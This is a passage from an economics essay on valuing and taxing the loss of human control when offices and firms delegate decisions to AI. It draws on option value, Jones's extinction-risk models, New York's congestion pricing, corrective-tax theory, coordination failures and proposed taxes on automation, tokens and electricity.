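Waiting makes sense only if the result is uncertain, the delegation is irreversible, and the office might learn something by waiting. If the office knew the result in advance, it would have nothing to learn. If it could reverse the delegation freely, it would have no reason to hold back. If it learned nothing by waiting, it would face the same gamble next year with an expected loss of 5, and would decline. Waiting would then be worth nothing, and even irreversibly delegating now would be better.

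Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone built on the land. A benefits office can learn some things without delegating, by watching offices in other countries. But it can learn other things only by delegating, such as how its own claimants fare and whether its own officials keep their skills. To learn these, it could start with a trial on a tenth of the claims. Even if the trial were irreversible, it would yield 1 this year. Next year it would yield 20 if the system succeeded and the office extended it to every claim, or −3 if the system failed. The expected total is 9.5, almost twice the value of delegating everything at once.

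A trial is less useful for learning about harms that appear only at scale. While officials still decide nine claims in ten, they can strike, spot a bad rule and take back the rest of the work, so the trial provides little evidence about an office that has lost those abilities. Waiting also hurts claimants who would have had a decision in days instead of weeks. They bear part of the 10 that the office forgoes this year, and an appraiser should count their loss as carefully as the loss of control.

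### Trading growth against extinction

A defender of cost-benefit analysis could accept all these corrections and still see nothing special in AI delegation. When governments set speed limits, they weigh the benefits of driving against the deaths it causes, although no one has found a way to drive without any danger. If an activity has both a good effect and a bad one, the appraiser values both and finds the level at which a little more of the activity would do as much harm as good. The choice is harder to avoid when the effects come together, but the appraiser can still calculate that level.

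*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), applies this reasoning to an extreme case. In its first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones says he made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. The only way to reduce the danger is to use AI for fewer years, so the model assumes that the benefit and the harm can't be separated.

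To compare the gain in consumption with the risk, Jones uses the value Americans put on a year of life, which is about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. One more year of AI gives people 10% more consumption but adds a 1% chance of losing something worth six times their consumption. That risk is equivalent to losing 6% of their consumption, which is less than the gain, so they should continue. But life becomes more valuable as people grow richer, and they should stop when a year of it is worth ten times their annual consumption.

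How soon that happens depends on how much people gain from becoming richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and they would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the gains shrink fast enough that wellbeing has a ceiling, they should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should not start at all.

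In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, and he calculates the largest risk worth taking. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, but when γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

| γ | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI gives infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10%, and death rates halve |
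|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If wellbeing has an upper limit, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of death. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people are then trading one risk of death for another.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that people will develop AI, with a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and that they can spend money to reduce that risk. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If a life is valued at $10 million, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. When Jones varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. These figures give no weight to future generations. In about a third of the simulations,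 the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

Together, these models support the defender's point. Jones gets an answer whether or not people can separate the harm from the benefit. When they can, they choose how much to spend on safety, and when they can't, they choose how much AI to use. The answers are very sensitive to assumptions. When γ rises from about 1 to 2, the acceptable risk falls from 35% to 5%, and nobody has observed how people feel about becoming 55 times richer. Jones presents the models as a way to understand the forces involved, not as a precise answer. The 2023 models also leave out the possibility of delaying AI until it is safer, which could matter a great deal, judging by the option-value calculation.

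Everyone in these models either dies or lives on to enjoy the benefits. For the question of control, the main omission is the case where people survive with less influence. The second model is easy to extend to this case. Suppose AI brings a risk of disempowerment instead of extinction, and disempowered people keep half the lifetime wellbeing AI would otherwise have given them. The loss is then half as bad as extinction, so the acceptable risk doubles, from 4.9% to 9.8% when γ is 2.

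The extension matters more if the loss of control is certain, as it may be when delegation itself causes it. With γ at 2, faster growth raises lifetime wellbeing by only about 5%, so a certain loss of control that reduced people's wellbeing by more than about 5% would cancel the gain. Barnett, who expects people to live comfortably off their property in an economy run by AI, would probably put the loss below 5%, and Kulveit and colleagues would put it far higher. The result therefore depends heavily on whose estimate is right, which the calculation cannot determine.

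### When people need control to redo the sum

Critics of this approach can reply that control is unlike other goods because people need it to weigh costs against benefits. They need it to find out what an AI system is doing, to work out what they care about and to act when they change their minds. If they give up control because of a mistaken analysis, they may be unable to correct the mistake.

People can still make a first valuation. Jones can price extinction, which would leave nobody to value anything, by using what living people would give up to survive. People can likewise say what control is worth to them before they lose it. A single delegation also seldom removes people's ability to reassess it. The benefits office decides claims, but auditors, journalists and voters can still judge whether it decides them well.

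An appraiser can also put a figure on the chance of correcting a mistake. Reversible delegation was worth 20 in the earlier example because the office was certain to notice a bad result and act on it. Suppose it does so only with probability *p*. The expected value is then

value of delegating = 5 + 15 × *p*

If the office is certain to correct a bad result, delegation is worth 20. If the office would never correct one, delegation is worth 5, the same as if it were irreversible, even if the contract allows cancellation. Delegating is better than waiting only if *p*, the probability that the office would correct a bad result, is more than one in three. On this view, being able to check decisions and take the work back is valuable because it raises *p*.

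A cost-benefit analysis can also include uncertainty about what people will want in the future. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) shows that this uncertainty can be a strong reason to conserve natural assets, and that under certain conditions it has the same effect as discounting future benefits less. By the same reasoning, people have a reason to keep control that they may later want more than they do now. But an AI assistant, unlike wilderness, may change how much its users want to decide for themselves. If it does, low demand for control in the future would not be independent evidence that they were right to give it up.

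The critics' reply is strongest when people delegate the means of correction. Suppose all ten offices have delegated reversibly, and independent auditors give each a 90% chance of correcting a bad result. Each delegation is worth 18.5. The audit office then proposes to delegate its own work to an AI system, which would lower that chance to 30% for every office. Each delegation would lose 9 in value and be worth 9.5, slightly less than waiting would have been worth. The audit office would record a saving in wages, while the total loss of 90 would be spread across the ten offices.

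An appraiser who knew these probabilities could still enter the 90 and advise against the proposal. In practice, though, the auditors would supply much of the evidence about how often the offices correct their mistakes. Once they were gone, the government would have to rely on the AI system's reports to estimate how reliable those reports were. A cost-benefit analysis is therefore much more trustworthy before such a delegation than after it, and a legislature might reasonably bar the delegation of some audit and appraisal work to AI instead of reconsidering it every year.

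## Setting a corrective tax when benefit and harm arise together

Once an appraiser has estimated the monetary value of the control that other people lose, a government can charge the ministry that amount for each claim it delegates. The tax could still work if the inseparability claim is right and the ministry can reduce the harm only by giving up some of its savings. Drivers in a crowded city face much the same choice, and charging them has worked.

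### New York's congestion charge

Someone who drives into Manhattan at nine in the morning delays other people by taking up the road space she needs for her trip, so no filter on the car can remove the delay. Vital City, a New York policy journal, reports that each minute a car spends in the busiest part of Manhattan delays the vehicles around it by two minutes in total. A driver who spends 20 minutes there therefore delays other people by 40 minutes, a loss of $20 if their time is worth $30 an hour. Without a charge, she will drive even if driving is worth only a dollar more to her than taking the subway. A $20 charge equals the value of the time other people lose, so she will drive only if driving is worth more than that to her, compared with the subway.

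Some of the harm from driving can be separated from the benefit. A driver could travel at night, when the streets are emptier, or take the subway if she only wants to arrive. But she can't drive on a full street without getting in somebody's way.

In January 2025, New York began charging drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. A passenger car pays $9 a day at busy times and a quarter of that overnight. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) uses Google Maps data to compare the city's traffic with a benchmark built from other large American cities, and estimates that the charge raised average speeds in the zone by 11%. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, perhaps because some drivers came back once they learned the roads were faster. The study found no detectable effect on fine-particle pollution, spending in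 shops and restaurants, or foot traffic.

Most of the benefit to drivers went to people who did not pay, because trips that never touched the zone became 0.4–1.9% faster and far outnumber trips into it. The people who pay do less well once the charge is counted. Trips into the zone became 3.7% faster and trips out of it 6.2% faster, so someone who used to drive for an hour each way saves less than six minutes a day. That is worth the $9 charge only if she values her time at about $96 an hour or more, not counting any benefit she gets from how the city spends the revenue.

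The reduction in traffic has lasted. According to the MTA, the transport authority that runs the charge, 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year than would have without the charge, a reduction of 11%. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) finds that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were another 3.4% below the same period of 2025. But the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds has fallen to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in its open records. This is compatible with Cook and colleagues' estimate, which compares New York with what would have happened without the charge. Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* calculates that speeds in the zone were falling by about 5% a year before the charge began, so traffic can be slower than it used to be and still faster than it would have been without the charge.

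The charge is also crude, because taxi passengers pay 75 cents a trip and ride-hailing passengers $1.50, although their cars take up as much road as private ones. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that this makes the scheme relatively ineffective, since private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone. SparkyData's figures fit their argument, with entries by cars, pickups and vans falling 7% between 2025 and 2026 while entries by taxis and other for-hire cars rose 2%.

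### A tax when nothing can be redesigned

Charging drivers works because some trips are worth less than the delay they cause, and drivers know better than the city which trips those are. A tax on delegation could work the same way if some claims are less worth delegating than others.

In the earlier calculations, every delegated claim saved the benefits office $45. Suppose instead that only the simplest claims save that much. Harder ones need extra documents and more computing, and on the hardest the AI system costs as much as an official. If the office delegates the easiest claims first, the saving per claim falls steadily from $45 to zero over the 100,000 claims. Suppose too that each delegated claim costs people outside the ministry $18 in lost control, and that no redesign can reduce that loss.

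Without a tax, the ministry delegates every claim, because even the hardest claims cost it no more to delegate than to handle itself. It saves an average of $22.50 a claim, or $2.25 million a year. The harm to others is $1.8 million, so the public as a whole gains only $450,000.

An $18 tax on each delegated claim makes the ministry stop delegating at 60,000 claims, because the next one would save it less than $18. Officials decide the other 40,000, where delegation would save the least. Savings fall to $1.89 million, but harm falls by more, to $1.08 million. The net gain therefore rises by $360,000, to $810,000, even though delegating a claim is as harmful as before.

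This tax preserves control only by reducing delegation, just as a tax on a dye works with no filter can reduce pollution only by reducing output. Its effect therefore depends on how many claims are barely worth delegating. If every claim saved $45, the ministry would pay the $18 tax on each and delegate as many as before. By the standard the tax is based on, that would be the right result, because delegating each claim would save more than the harm it caused. But a legislature that wanted officials to keep deciding some claims would not get that from the tax, and might prefer to limit how many claims the ministry can delegate.

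### Taxing the claim or taxing the harm

Now suppose the office does have a redesign available: it can spend $6 a claim on review, which cuts the harm from $18 to $6. As with the filter at the dye works, the ministry will pay for this only if the tax falls on the harm and not on delegating. It then pays $12 a claim, $6 for review and $6 in tax, instead of $18 in tax.

| Policy | Claims delegated | Savings | Cost of review | Harm | Net gain |
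|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100,000 | $2,250,000 | $0 | $1,800,000 | $450,000 |
| $18 tax on each delegated claim | 60,000 | $1,890,000 | $0 | $1,080,000 | $810,000 |
| Tax on the harm | 73,333 | $2,090,000 | $440,000 | $440,000 | $1,210,000 |

The ministry delegates more claims under the tax on harm than under the tax on the act, yet does less than half as much damage. Taxing the act forgoes $400,000 a year, the difference between the last two rows. The public would lose the same amount if no such review were possible.

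To tax the harm, however, the tax authority has to know whether the review took place. The one-minute signature described earlier costs 50 cents a claim and does not reduce the harm. If the authority accepts it as a review and lowers the tax to $6, the ministry will pay $6.50 a claim instead of $12. It will delegate about 85,600 claims, each still doing $18 of harm, and the net gain will be about $620,000, which is less than under the plain tax on the act. Carbon is easier to tax because the carbon in a fuel largely determines how much carbon dioxide it will release, and an inspector can measure that carbon without watching the fuel burn.

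A tax on the act also treats all claims alike. Suppose that half of the 100,000 claims are routine changes of address, which do no harm when an AI system handles them, and the other half are disputes over someone's only income, which do $36 of harm each. The average harm is still $18, and an $18 tax on every claim still raises the net gain from $450,000 to $810,000 if savings are distributed the same way in both groups. Taxing only the disputes, at $36 each, would raise it to $1.17 million, so the flat tax achieves half of the possible increase.

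Studies of road charging differ considerably on how large such losses are in practice. *For Whom the Bridge Tolls* finds that the best feasible road charge in San Francisco would achieve only 33% of the welfare gain from charging drivers for the damage done by each trip. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub, 2026), which compares a flat toll with one that varies continuously over the day, is more encouraging. In its simulations of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge and New York's congestion pricing zone, a flat toll leaves the total cost of travel at most 8–25% above the minimum, and less than 1% above it in conditions that match the tolls now in force. The gap widens when public transport is a much worse option than driving.

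These results measure different things. Jalota and colleagues model a single bridge or zone where every car adds equally to the queue, so they mainly measure what is lost when a toll doesn't vary with the time of day. The San Francisco comparison is with a charge tailored to each trip. A flat tax on delegation would likewise work well if each claim caused similar harm, and badly if a few kinds of claim caused most of it.

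### Setting the tax too high or too low

Even for a single kind of claim, nobody knows the harm to the dollar. In the example without review, a government that estimated the harm at half its true value would set the tax at $9. The ministry would delegate 80,000 claims, and the net gain would be $720,000, which achieves three-quarters of the correct tax's improvement over having no tax. A government that estimated the harm at twice its true value would set the tax at $36. The ministry would delegate only 20,000 claims, and the net gain would be $450,000, the same as with no tax.

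When savings fall steadily, as they do here, a tax set at a fraction *f* of the true harm achieves this share of the possible improvement:

share = 1 − (1 − *f*)²

Even a quarter of the right tax achieves 44% of the gain, because the first few dollars stop the office from delegating claims that were hardly worth delegating. The same reasoning may explain why New York's charge can do a lot of good even though Vital City considers it a small fraction of what driving costs other people. So a government that is unsure of the harm has some reason to start low. This assumes that the harm per claim is constant. If the first 20,000 delegations do little damage and the next 20,000 leave the office unable to recover, a tax that is slightly too low could be a serious mistake.

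The uncertainty about lost control also exceeds a factor of two. In the earlier extension of Jones's model, the answer depended on whether disempowered people would lose less than 5% of their wellbeing or far more. With estimates that far apart, a tax could easily do more harm than no tax.

### When one party's best choice depends on another's

The example so far has assumed that only one office delegates and that each claim does the same harm regardless of what anyone else does. In *Externalities, Welfare, and the Theory of Games* (1962), the economists Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston studied two firms that affect each other. They concluded that corrective taxes work if the externality is additive, meaning that one firm's activity does not change the cost of the other's next unit, but fail otherwise.

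Two offices can illustrate the difference. Office A delegates *a* batches of claims and office B delegates *b* batches. Each batch saves its own office 12, before costs. In the additive case, B's AI system sends some people to A by mistake, and A has to spend 2 sorting out the confusion from each of B's batches. A's costs are then

*a*² + 2*b*

A does best to delegate six batches, because the sixth adds just enough savings to cover its own cost and a seventh would not. B's choice makes A poorer, but six is still A's best option whether B delegates one batch or ten. Delegating six is therefore a dominant strategy, the game theory term for an option that is best whatever others do. If the offices affect each other in the same way, the tax is also easy to set. A tax of 2 a batch on each office makes both cut back from six batches to five, which raises their joint gain from 48 to 50.

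Now suppose that both offices hire from one pool of temporary staff to correct their systems' errors. The more B delegates, the more A has to pay for each correction. A's costs become

*a*² + ½*ab*

A's best choice is now 6 − *b*/4. A should delegate six batches if B delegates none, but four and a half if B delegates six, so each has to guess what the other will do. The tax authority has a related problem because one more batch from B costs A an extra ½*a*. The right tax on B therefore depends on how much A delegates, which depends on B's choice and on the tax that A pays.

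Davis and Whinston saw no way to predict which outputs such firms would choose. They thought there might be no equilibrium, meaning that whatever outputs the two firms chose, at least one would want to change its own. They wrote that a regulator might need information about "the psychologies of the managers".

The second example is more hopeful, because the authority can find the right tax without direct knowledge of the offices' preferences, although it has to measure the harm several times. Without a tax, both offices settle at 4.8 batches, since that is each one's best reply to the other, and one more batch from either harms the other by 2.4. If the authority sets the tax at 2.4, both cut back to 3.84, where the harm from another batch is only 1.92. If it then lowers the tax to 1.92, they rise to about 4.03. A few more adjustments bring them to four batches each and a tax of 2, which gives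 them the largest joint gain available.

### Replies to Davis and Whinston

Jetzer, in *On Internalizing Externalities*, recounts the exchange that followed. In 1964, Wellisz published a general proof that a definite system of taxes and subsidies exists even when externalities are not additive. Davis and Whinston replied two years later that no general method could solve the equations. Jetzer sides with Wellisz, because a solution can be proved to exist without a method for finding it. A tax authority also needs that method, or at least a way to approach the solution step by step.

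Jetzer also shows, with an example James Meade gave in 1952, that a firm can have a dominant strategy without the externality being additive. New forests bring more rain, which multiplies the wheat harvest nearby instead of adding a fixed amount to it. If a farmer's workers and machines are already fixed, the way of using them that gives him the most wheat in a dry year also gives him the most in a wet one, so he need not guess how many trees his neighbour will plant. But if he hires by the day, more rain makes another worker more worth hiring, and his best choice again depends on the neighbour. An office that hires temporary staff to correct its AI system's errors is in the same position as the farmer who hires by the day.

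Congestion is non-additive, because a driver's next mile takes longer when other people are on the road. Cook and colleagues find that removing a few cars speeds up the rest considerably. New York's congestion charge has still succeeded, so non-additivity alone does not prevent a corrective tax from working.

When more people drive, driving becomes less attractive and some of them stop. This self-correction is probably why the charge did not fail. *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2005) shows that in a broad class of such cases, a government can bring people to the efficient outcome from any starting point by charging each person for the harm they currently cause and adjusting the charge as behaviour changes. The main condition is that the total net benefit rises at a diminishing rate and then falls, so it has a single peak.

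The earlier example of ten offices meets this condition. Each office gained 10 by delegating, but the public did best when only five did. A fixed tax cannot produce that result when the offices are identical. At a tax of 9, all ten would delegate, and at 11 none would. Suppose instead that the treasury charges every delegating office the harm added by the most recent office to delegate, which is 9 when five delegate and 11 when six do. Five offices then gain by delegating, and a sixth would lose. If six or more already delegate, some will stop until only five do, provided they can still do the work themselves.

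### Harm that disappears when the victim gives up

An additive externality can also cause problems, as Montgomery pointed out in *Separability, Externalities, and Competitive Equilibrium* (1974). A firm harmed by pollution can always shut down, after which further pollution does it no harm, so the total benefit may have more than one peak.

In the dye works example without the filter, each batch costs the fishing boats $50. If the boats now earned only $215 a day when the river is clean, four batches would leave them with $15. A fifth would put them at a loss, so they would stay in harbour.

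| Batches | Profit from dye | Earnings from fishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $215 | $215 |
| 1 | $100 | $165 | $265 |
| 2 | $180 | $115 | $295 |
| 3 | $240 | $65 | $305 |
| 4 | $280 | $15 | $295 |
| 5 | $300 | $0 | $300 |

The total is highest at three batches, with a second, lower peak at five. If an inspector visits while the works is making three, she finds that another batch would cost the boats $50, and a tax of $50 keeps the owner at three. If she visits while the works is making five, she finds the boats tied up and calculates that the fifth batch costs them $15. The owner keeps making five under a $15 tax, since even the last batch earns $20. Both taxes correctly match the marginal external harm at the time of the visit, but the second leaves the works at the worse level of output.

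Delegation could produce the same pattern. While the benefits office still has officials who can take over, each further step towards full automation endangers its ability to take the work back. Once those officials have left and nobody remembers how the work was done, delegating more claims does little additional damage. A tax authority that measured the harm only then would conclude that very little tax was due.

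*Separability and vanishing externalities* goes further and argues that the assumptions needed for taxes and private bargaining to work properly also rule out any observable externality. This is better evidence that corrective taxes never work perfectly than that they do no good. Taken strictly, the argument would discredit every corrective tax ever levied, yet New York's charge made traffic faster even though it violates most of the textbook assumptions.

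### Ten offices and their fallbacks

The difficulty is worst when people's choices reinforce one another. Suppose each of ten offices has an AI system and can also keep enough trained officials to decide claims by hand if the system fails. Keeping this fallback costs 8. An office whose system fails needs other offices' help with the backlog, so a fallback is worth 12 if at least five other offices also keep one, and only 2 otherwise.

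If all ten keep a fallback, each gains 4 and the total is 40. No office wants to drop its fallback, because it would save 8 and lose 12. If none keeps a fallback, the total is zero, and no office wants to add one, because it would spend 8 on a fallback worth 2. Both situations are stable, although every office prefers the first.

The usual rule is to tax an office for the harm it does to the others by dropping its fallback. When all ten offices have one, an office that drops its fallback does no harm, because each of the other nine still has eight others to rely on, which is more than enough. When no office has a fallback, an office that stays without one also does no harm, because a single fallback would not help the other nine. The correct tax is therefore zero in both situations, so it does nothing to move the offices from the worse one to the better one. One office's choice affects the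 others only at the threshold. If six offices have fallbacks and one drops its own, the other five lose 10 each.

Sturm (2023), in *How to Fix a Coordination Failure*, describes the same problem in industrial policy. Workers in a new industry may be productive only if others join it. A subsidy equal to the benefit that one more worker brings to those already there is zero when nobody is there, so everyone may stay away. Pigou recognized this difficulty and compared such outcomes to several hilltops, only one of which is the highest.

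Prices can lead people to the efficient outcome, but every way of doing this requires more from the government than an ordinary tax does. Sandholm's other 2005 paper, *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*, relies on people's mistakes. In his model, people usually choose what is best for them but occasionally do not, and mistakes that would hurt them more are rarer. He proves that if people always pay for the harm they currently cause, and mistakes are rare enough, they will spend most of their time at the efficient outcome in the long run.

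If none of the ten offices had a fallback, five would each have to keep one by mistake, at a loss of 6 each or 30 in all, before the rest had reason to join them. If all ten had fallbacks, five would have to drop theirs, at a loss of 4 each or 20 in all, before the rest had reason to follow. The second shift requires a smaller total loss, so without a tax the offices would tend to end up with no fallbacks. Sandholm's price would charge an office 50 for dropping its fallback when six have them, which raises the total loss for that shift to 70, so in the long run the offices would mostly keep their fallbacks. But getting there could take a very long time if five separate ministries must first train officials they see no use for.

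Sturm proposes paying people for how their choices influence what others do next, as well as for the direct effects. Suppose the ten offices decide in turn and the first four have not kept a fallback. If the fifth keeps one, the last five can follow, bringing the number with fallbacks to six and the total gain to 24. If it does not, at most five can keep one, and the gain is lost. An ordinary subsidy takes the other offices' behaviour as given, so it does not reward the fifth office for its influence on later ones. Sturm's policy would make the fifth office 24 better off for keeping its fallback. He proves that every equilibrium under such a policy is efficient if people act one after another and can see earlier choices. The practical gain may be small. In a model fitted to South Korea's heavy-industry drive in the 1970s, the policy adds only about 2% to the value those industries produced,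 compared with the worst outcome under ordinary subsidies.

For ten offices of one government, a promise might be enough. The treasury could guarantee to pay 10 to any office that keeps a fallback when fewer than five others do. Every office would then gain 4 by keeping one whatever the rest did, so all ten would, and the treasury would never have to pay. If it promised only 5, a fallback without enough partners would be worth 7, including the payment, and cost 8, so the offices could remain without fallbacks. The offices also have to believe that the treasury would pay if too few of them kept fallbacks, even though paying would then be expensive.

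Measurement and interdependence are therefore more serious obstacles to a corrective tax than inseparability. In the benefits office, inseparability cut what a well-set tax could achieve from $760,000 a year to $360,000, which is still worth having. Setting the tax at twice the right level eliminated the $360,000, and sham reviews eliminated most of the $760,000. For the ten offices, even a perfectly measured tax achieved nothing. A government that wants to use such a tax would do best to measure how the offices rely on one another while they still have their fallbacks, because once those are gone, each office can truthfully show that restoring its own would not be worth the money.

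## Choosing what to tax and where the revenue goes

A government cannot measure lost control directly, so if it wants to tax that loss, it has to tax something measurable instead. Economists and lawmakers have proposed taxing automated jobs, the text that AI systems produce, the computing power and electricity they use, and the AI services that consumers buy. All of these taxes would discourage some delegation, but not always the kind that reduces other people's control. Where the revenue goes also matters, because a government that relies on taxes from AI needs its citizens less.

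### A tax on replacing workers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives the fullest model of a corrective tax on automation. In the model, when a firm replaces workers with AI, those workers spend less, and other firms bear most of the lost sales.

The model has *N* identical firms selling the same product. Each firm chooses the share *α* of its tasks that AI will do. Automating a task saves *s*, which is the worker's wage minus the cost of the AI. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others, and firms start with the easiest, so there is also an integration cost of *kα*²/2, averaged over all the firm's tasks. A higher *k* means that integration is harder. Finally, each automated task reduces spending on the product by

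*ℓ* = *λ* × (1 − *η*) × *w*

Here *w* is the wage, *η* is the share of it that the displaced worker recovers through a new job or benefits, and *λ* is the share of their income that workers spend on the product.

The firms divide the market equally, so a firm that automates one more task loses only *ℓ*/*N* in sales. Its net gain from that task is *s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα*, and it keeps automating until the gain reaches zero:

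firm's choice: *α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

Firms that decided together would count the whole loss:

joint optimum: *α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*

A tax on each automated task reduces the saving *s*. It brings the firm's choice down to the joint optimum if it equals the part of the loss that falls on other firms:

tax = *ℓ* × (1 − 1/*N*)

For example, if the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.4, *s* is 0.6. If displaced workers recover a fifth of their wages and workers spend 60% of their income on the product, *ℓ* is 0.48. The table shows the result for ten firms when *k* is 1.

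| | Each firm decides alone | Firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 55% | 12% |
| Change in profit per task | −0.086 | +0.007 |
| Fall in workers' income | 44% | 10% |

The tax is 0.432 per automated task, or 43% of a wage. Without it, workers and owners both end up worse off than if nobody had automated anything. One firm cannot avoid this outcome by automating less, because if it stopped at 12% while the others went on to 55%, it would forgo another 0.093 of profit per task.

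The externality is additive, so a firm's best choice does not depend on what other firms do, and a single fixed tax corrects the externality. If AI also raises output, each firm has a further incentive to automate because it can take customers from its rivals. These gains cancel out when every firm automates, so the tax has to be higher to offset the added incentive.

A tax on profits would not change how much a firm automates, because the level of automation that gives it the most profit before tax also gives it the most after tax. A universal basic income paid from general revenue would support people who lost their jobs, but a firm would gain just as much as before by automating the next task.

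### Whether the lost spending is really lost

Critics can object that the lost wages become profits. If the owners save those profits, interest rates would fall until somebody else borrows and spends the money. Total demand would then recover, and there would be nothing for the tax to correct.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this for an economy in which markets adjust smoothly. They reply that interest rates cannot fall much when they are already near zero, and that displaced workers usually cannot borrow against wages they may never earn. They add that rich owners buy few extra mass-market goods, and that the makers of those goods cannot quickly switch to luxuries. These points are reasonable, but the model cannot test them all because it covers a single period and has no interest rate. There is also little sign of the problem so far. US employers announced more than a million job cuts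 in 2025 and cited AI in about 55,000 of them, roughly one in twenty. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they may have identified a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way.

Even if the reply is right, the tax prices lost sales, not lost control. If the $50 cost of an official's decision at the benefits office is all wages, then with the same values of *λ* and *η*, each automated decision would cost other businesses $24 in sales. The ministry has no sales to lose, so it would owe the full $24. It would owe this whether or not claimants could appeal and whether or not it kept any trained staff.

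The tax can fall as the loss of control grows. A monopolist would pay no tax because it bears the whole loss of sales itself, but the workers it replaced would still lose their leverage. If the government fully replaced displaced workers' wages, *ℓ* and the tax would both be zero, although employers might never need those workers again. If integration became ten times cheaper, with *k* at 0.1, the firms would automate every task whether they decided alone or together, so the tax would have nothing to correct even though workers would have lost the most leverage. For an economy like that, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits.

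### Tokens, computing power and electricity

AI companies often charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage surcharge on tokens at the point of sale, partly to reduce the risk of the gradual disempowerment of citizens. The country where the customer uses the system would collect the money, even if the company and its computers were elsewhere.

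Two hypothetical examples show how poorly token counts measure lost control. A student spends an evening with an AI tutor and uses 20,000 tokens. A bank's AI system approves a mortgage with a one-line order that uses 20. At $10 per million tokens, the student's session costs 20 cents, and a 10% tax adds 2 cents. The tax on the bank's order would be a thousandth of that. Yet the student has given up little control, particularly if the tutor only offers hints, while the bank's system has decided whether someone can buy a house. The system would also use tokens to read the application, but their number would depend on the length of the form, not on what was at stake.

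A refusal with a page of reasons would incur more tax than a bare refusal, although the applicant needs the reasons to contest it. The difference would be less than a tenth of a cent, too little to change what the bank does, but the tax should not favor refusals without reasons.

Counting tokens is also hard. The number depends on the language and on the software that splits up the text, and some systems produce long chains of reasoning that outsiders never see. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check the counts. If that failed, the government would charge an average rate for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the system's internal workings. They rate the tax as highly auditable but acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out the first two methods, so auditors would need the third for now. A company that ran an open model on its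 own machines could avoid the tax unless the government tracked its chips.

Computing power may be easier to audit than tokens. Irwin and colleagues object to taxing it because a company that halved the computation needed to write the same website code would pay half the tax while displacing just as much human work. But a token tax has a similar flaw, since a company whose system gave shorter answers would pay less for the same decisions.

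Electricity is easier still, because utilities already meter it. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) report that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Such a tax suits the harm data centres do by straining the grid and raising their neighbours' bills. But it applies in the same way whether the electricity is used for the tutor, the bank or streaming a film.

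Faivre and Cen match different taxes to different harms, but they warn that some harms may be poorly suited to any tax, especially violations of rights such as privacy loss and discrimination. Some losses of human control are also violations of rights. A claimant who cannot contest a refusal may have lost something the law should guarantee her, however much the ministry is willing to pay.

### Taxing consumers or businesses

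Irwin and colleagues would exempt businesses that buy AI for their own use, following advice from Korinek and Lockwood (2026). That advice rests on a result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971. Under certain conditions, a government that needs revenue should tax what people finally consume and leave the inputs to production alone, because taxing inputs pushes firms towards more wasteful methods. A chatbot subscription is consumption, while chips and factory robots are inputs. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), a summary for policymakers, Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax consumer chatbots but not AI used in manufacturing or research. They compare a tax on AI hardware to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.)

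This is sensible advice for raising revenue, but a tax on lost control should do nearly the opposite. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan her holiday bears most of any loss of control herself, but when a bank, an employer or a landlord delegates a decision, much of the loss falls on other people. The exemption covers the second kind of use, so a firm could replace its whole staff with AI and owe no token tax. Irwin and colleagues present the tax as a way to put human and automated labour on an equal footing, but with this exemption it could not do so inside firms, where most people work.

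If the government counted the benefits office as a final consumer, the tax would have little effect there either. An AI decision there costs $5, so a 10% surcharge would add at most 50 cents. In the earlier example, where the saving per claim falls steadily from $45 to zero, the ministry would take back only about 1,100 of its 100,000 claims.

Korinek and Lockwood do see one reason to tax AI in production. They cite Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that taxing technology that replaces workers can steer inventors towards technology that makes workers more productive. This might preserve some leverage for workers, because employers would still need people to use the technology. However, the tax stops working once human labour has lost most of its value.

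### Tying the rate to wages

Nobody knows whether AI will mainly replace workers or make them more valuable. Choi and Connell, in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, argue that any fixed policy could therefore do serious damage. They propose a national sales tax on AI use, with a rate that rises when real wages fall and turns into a subsidy when real wages rise. An independent labour-market body would set the rate. Of the policies they compared in their model, only this one improved welfare in both cases.

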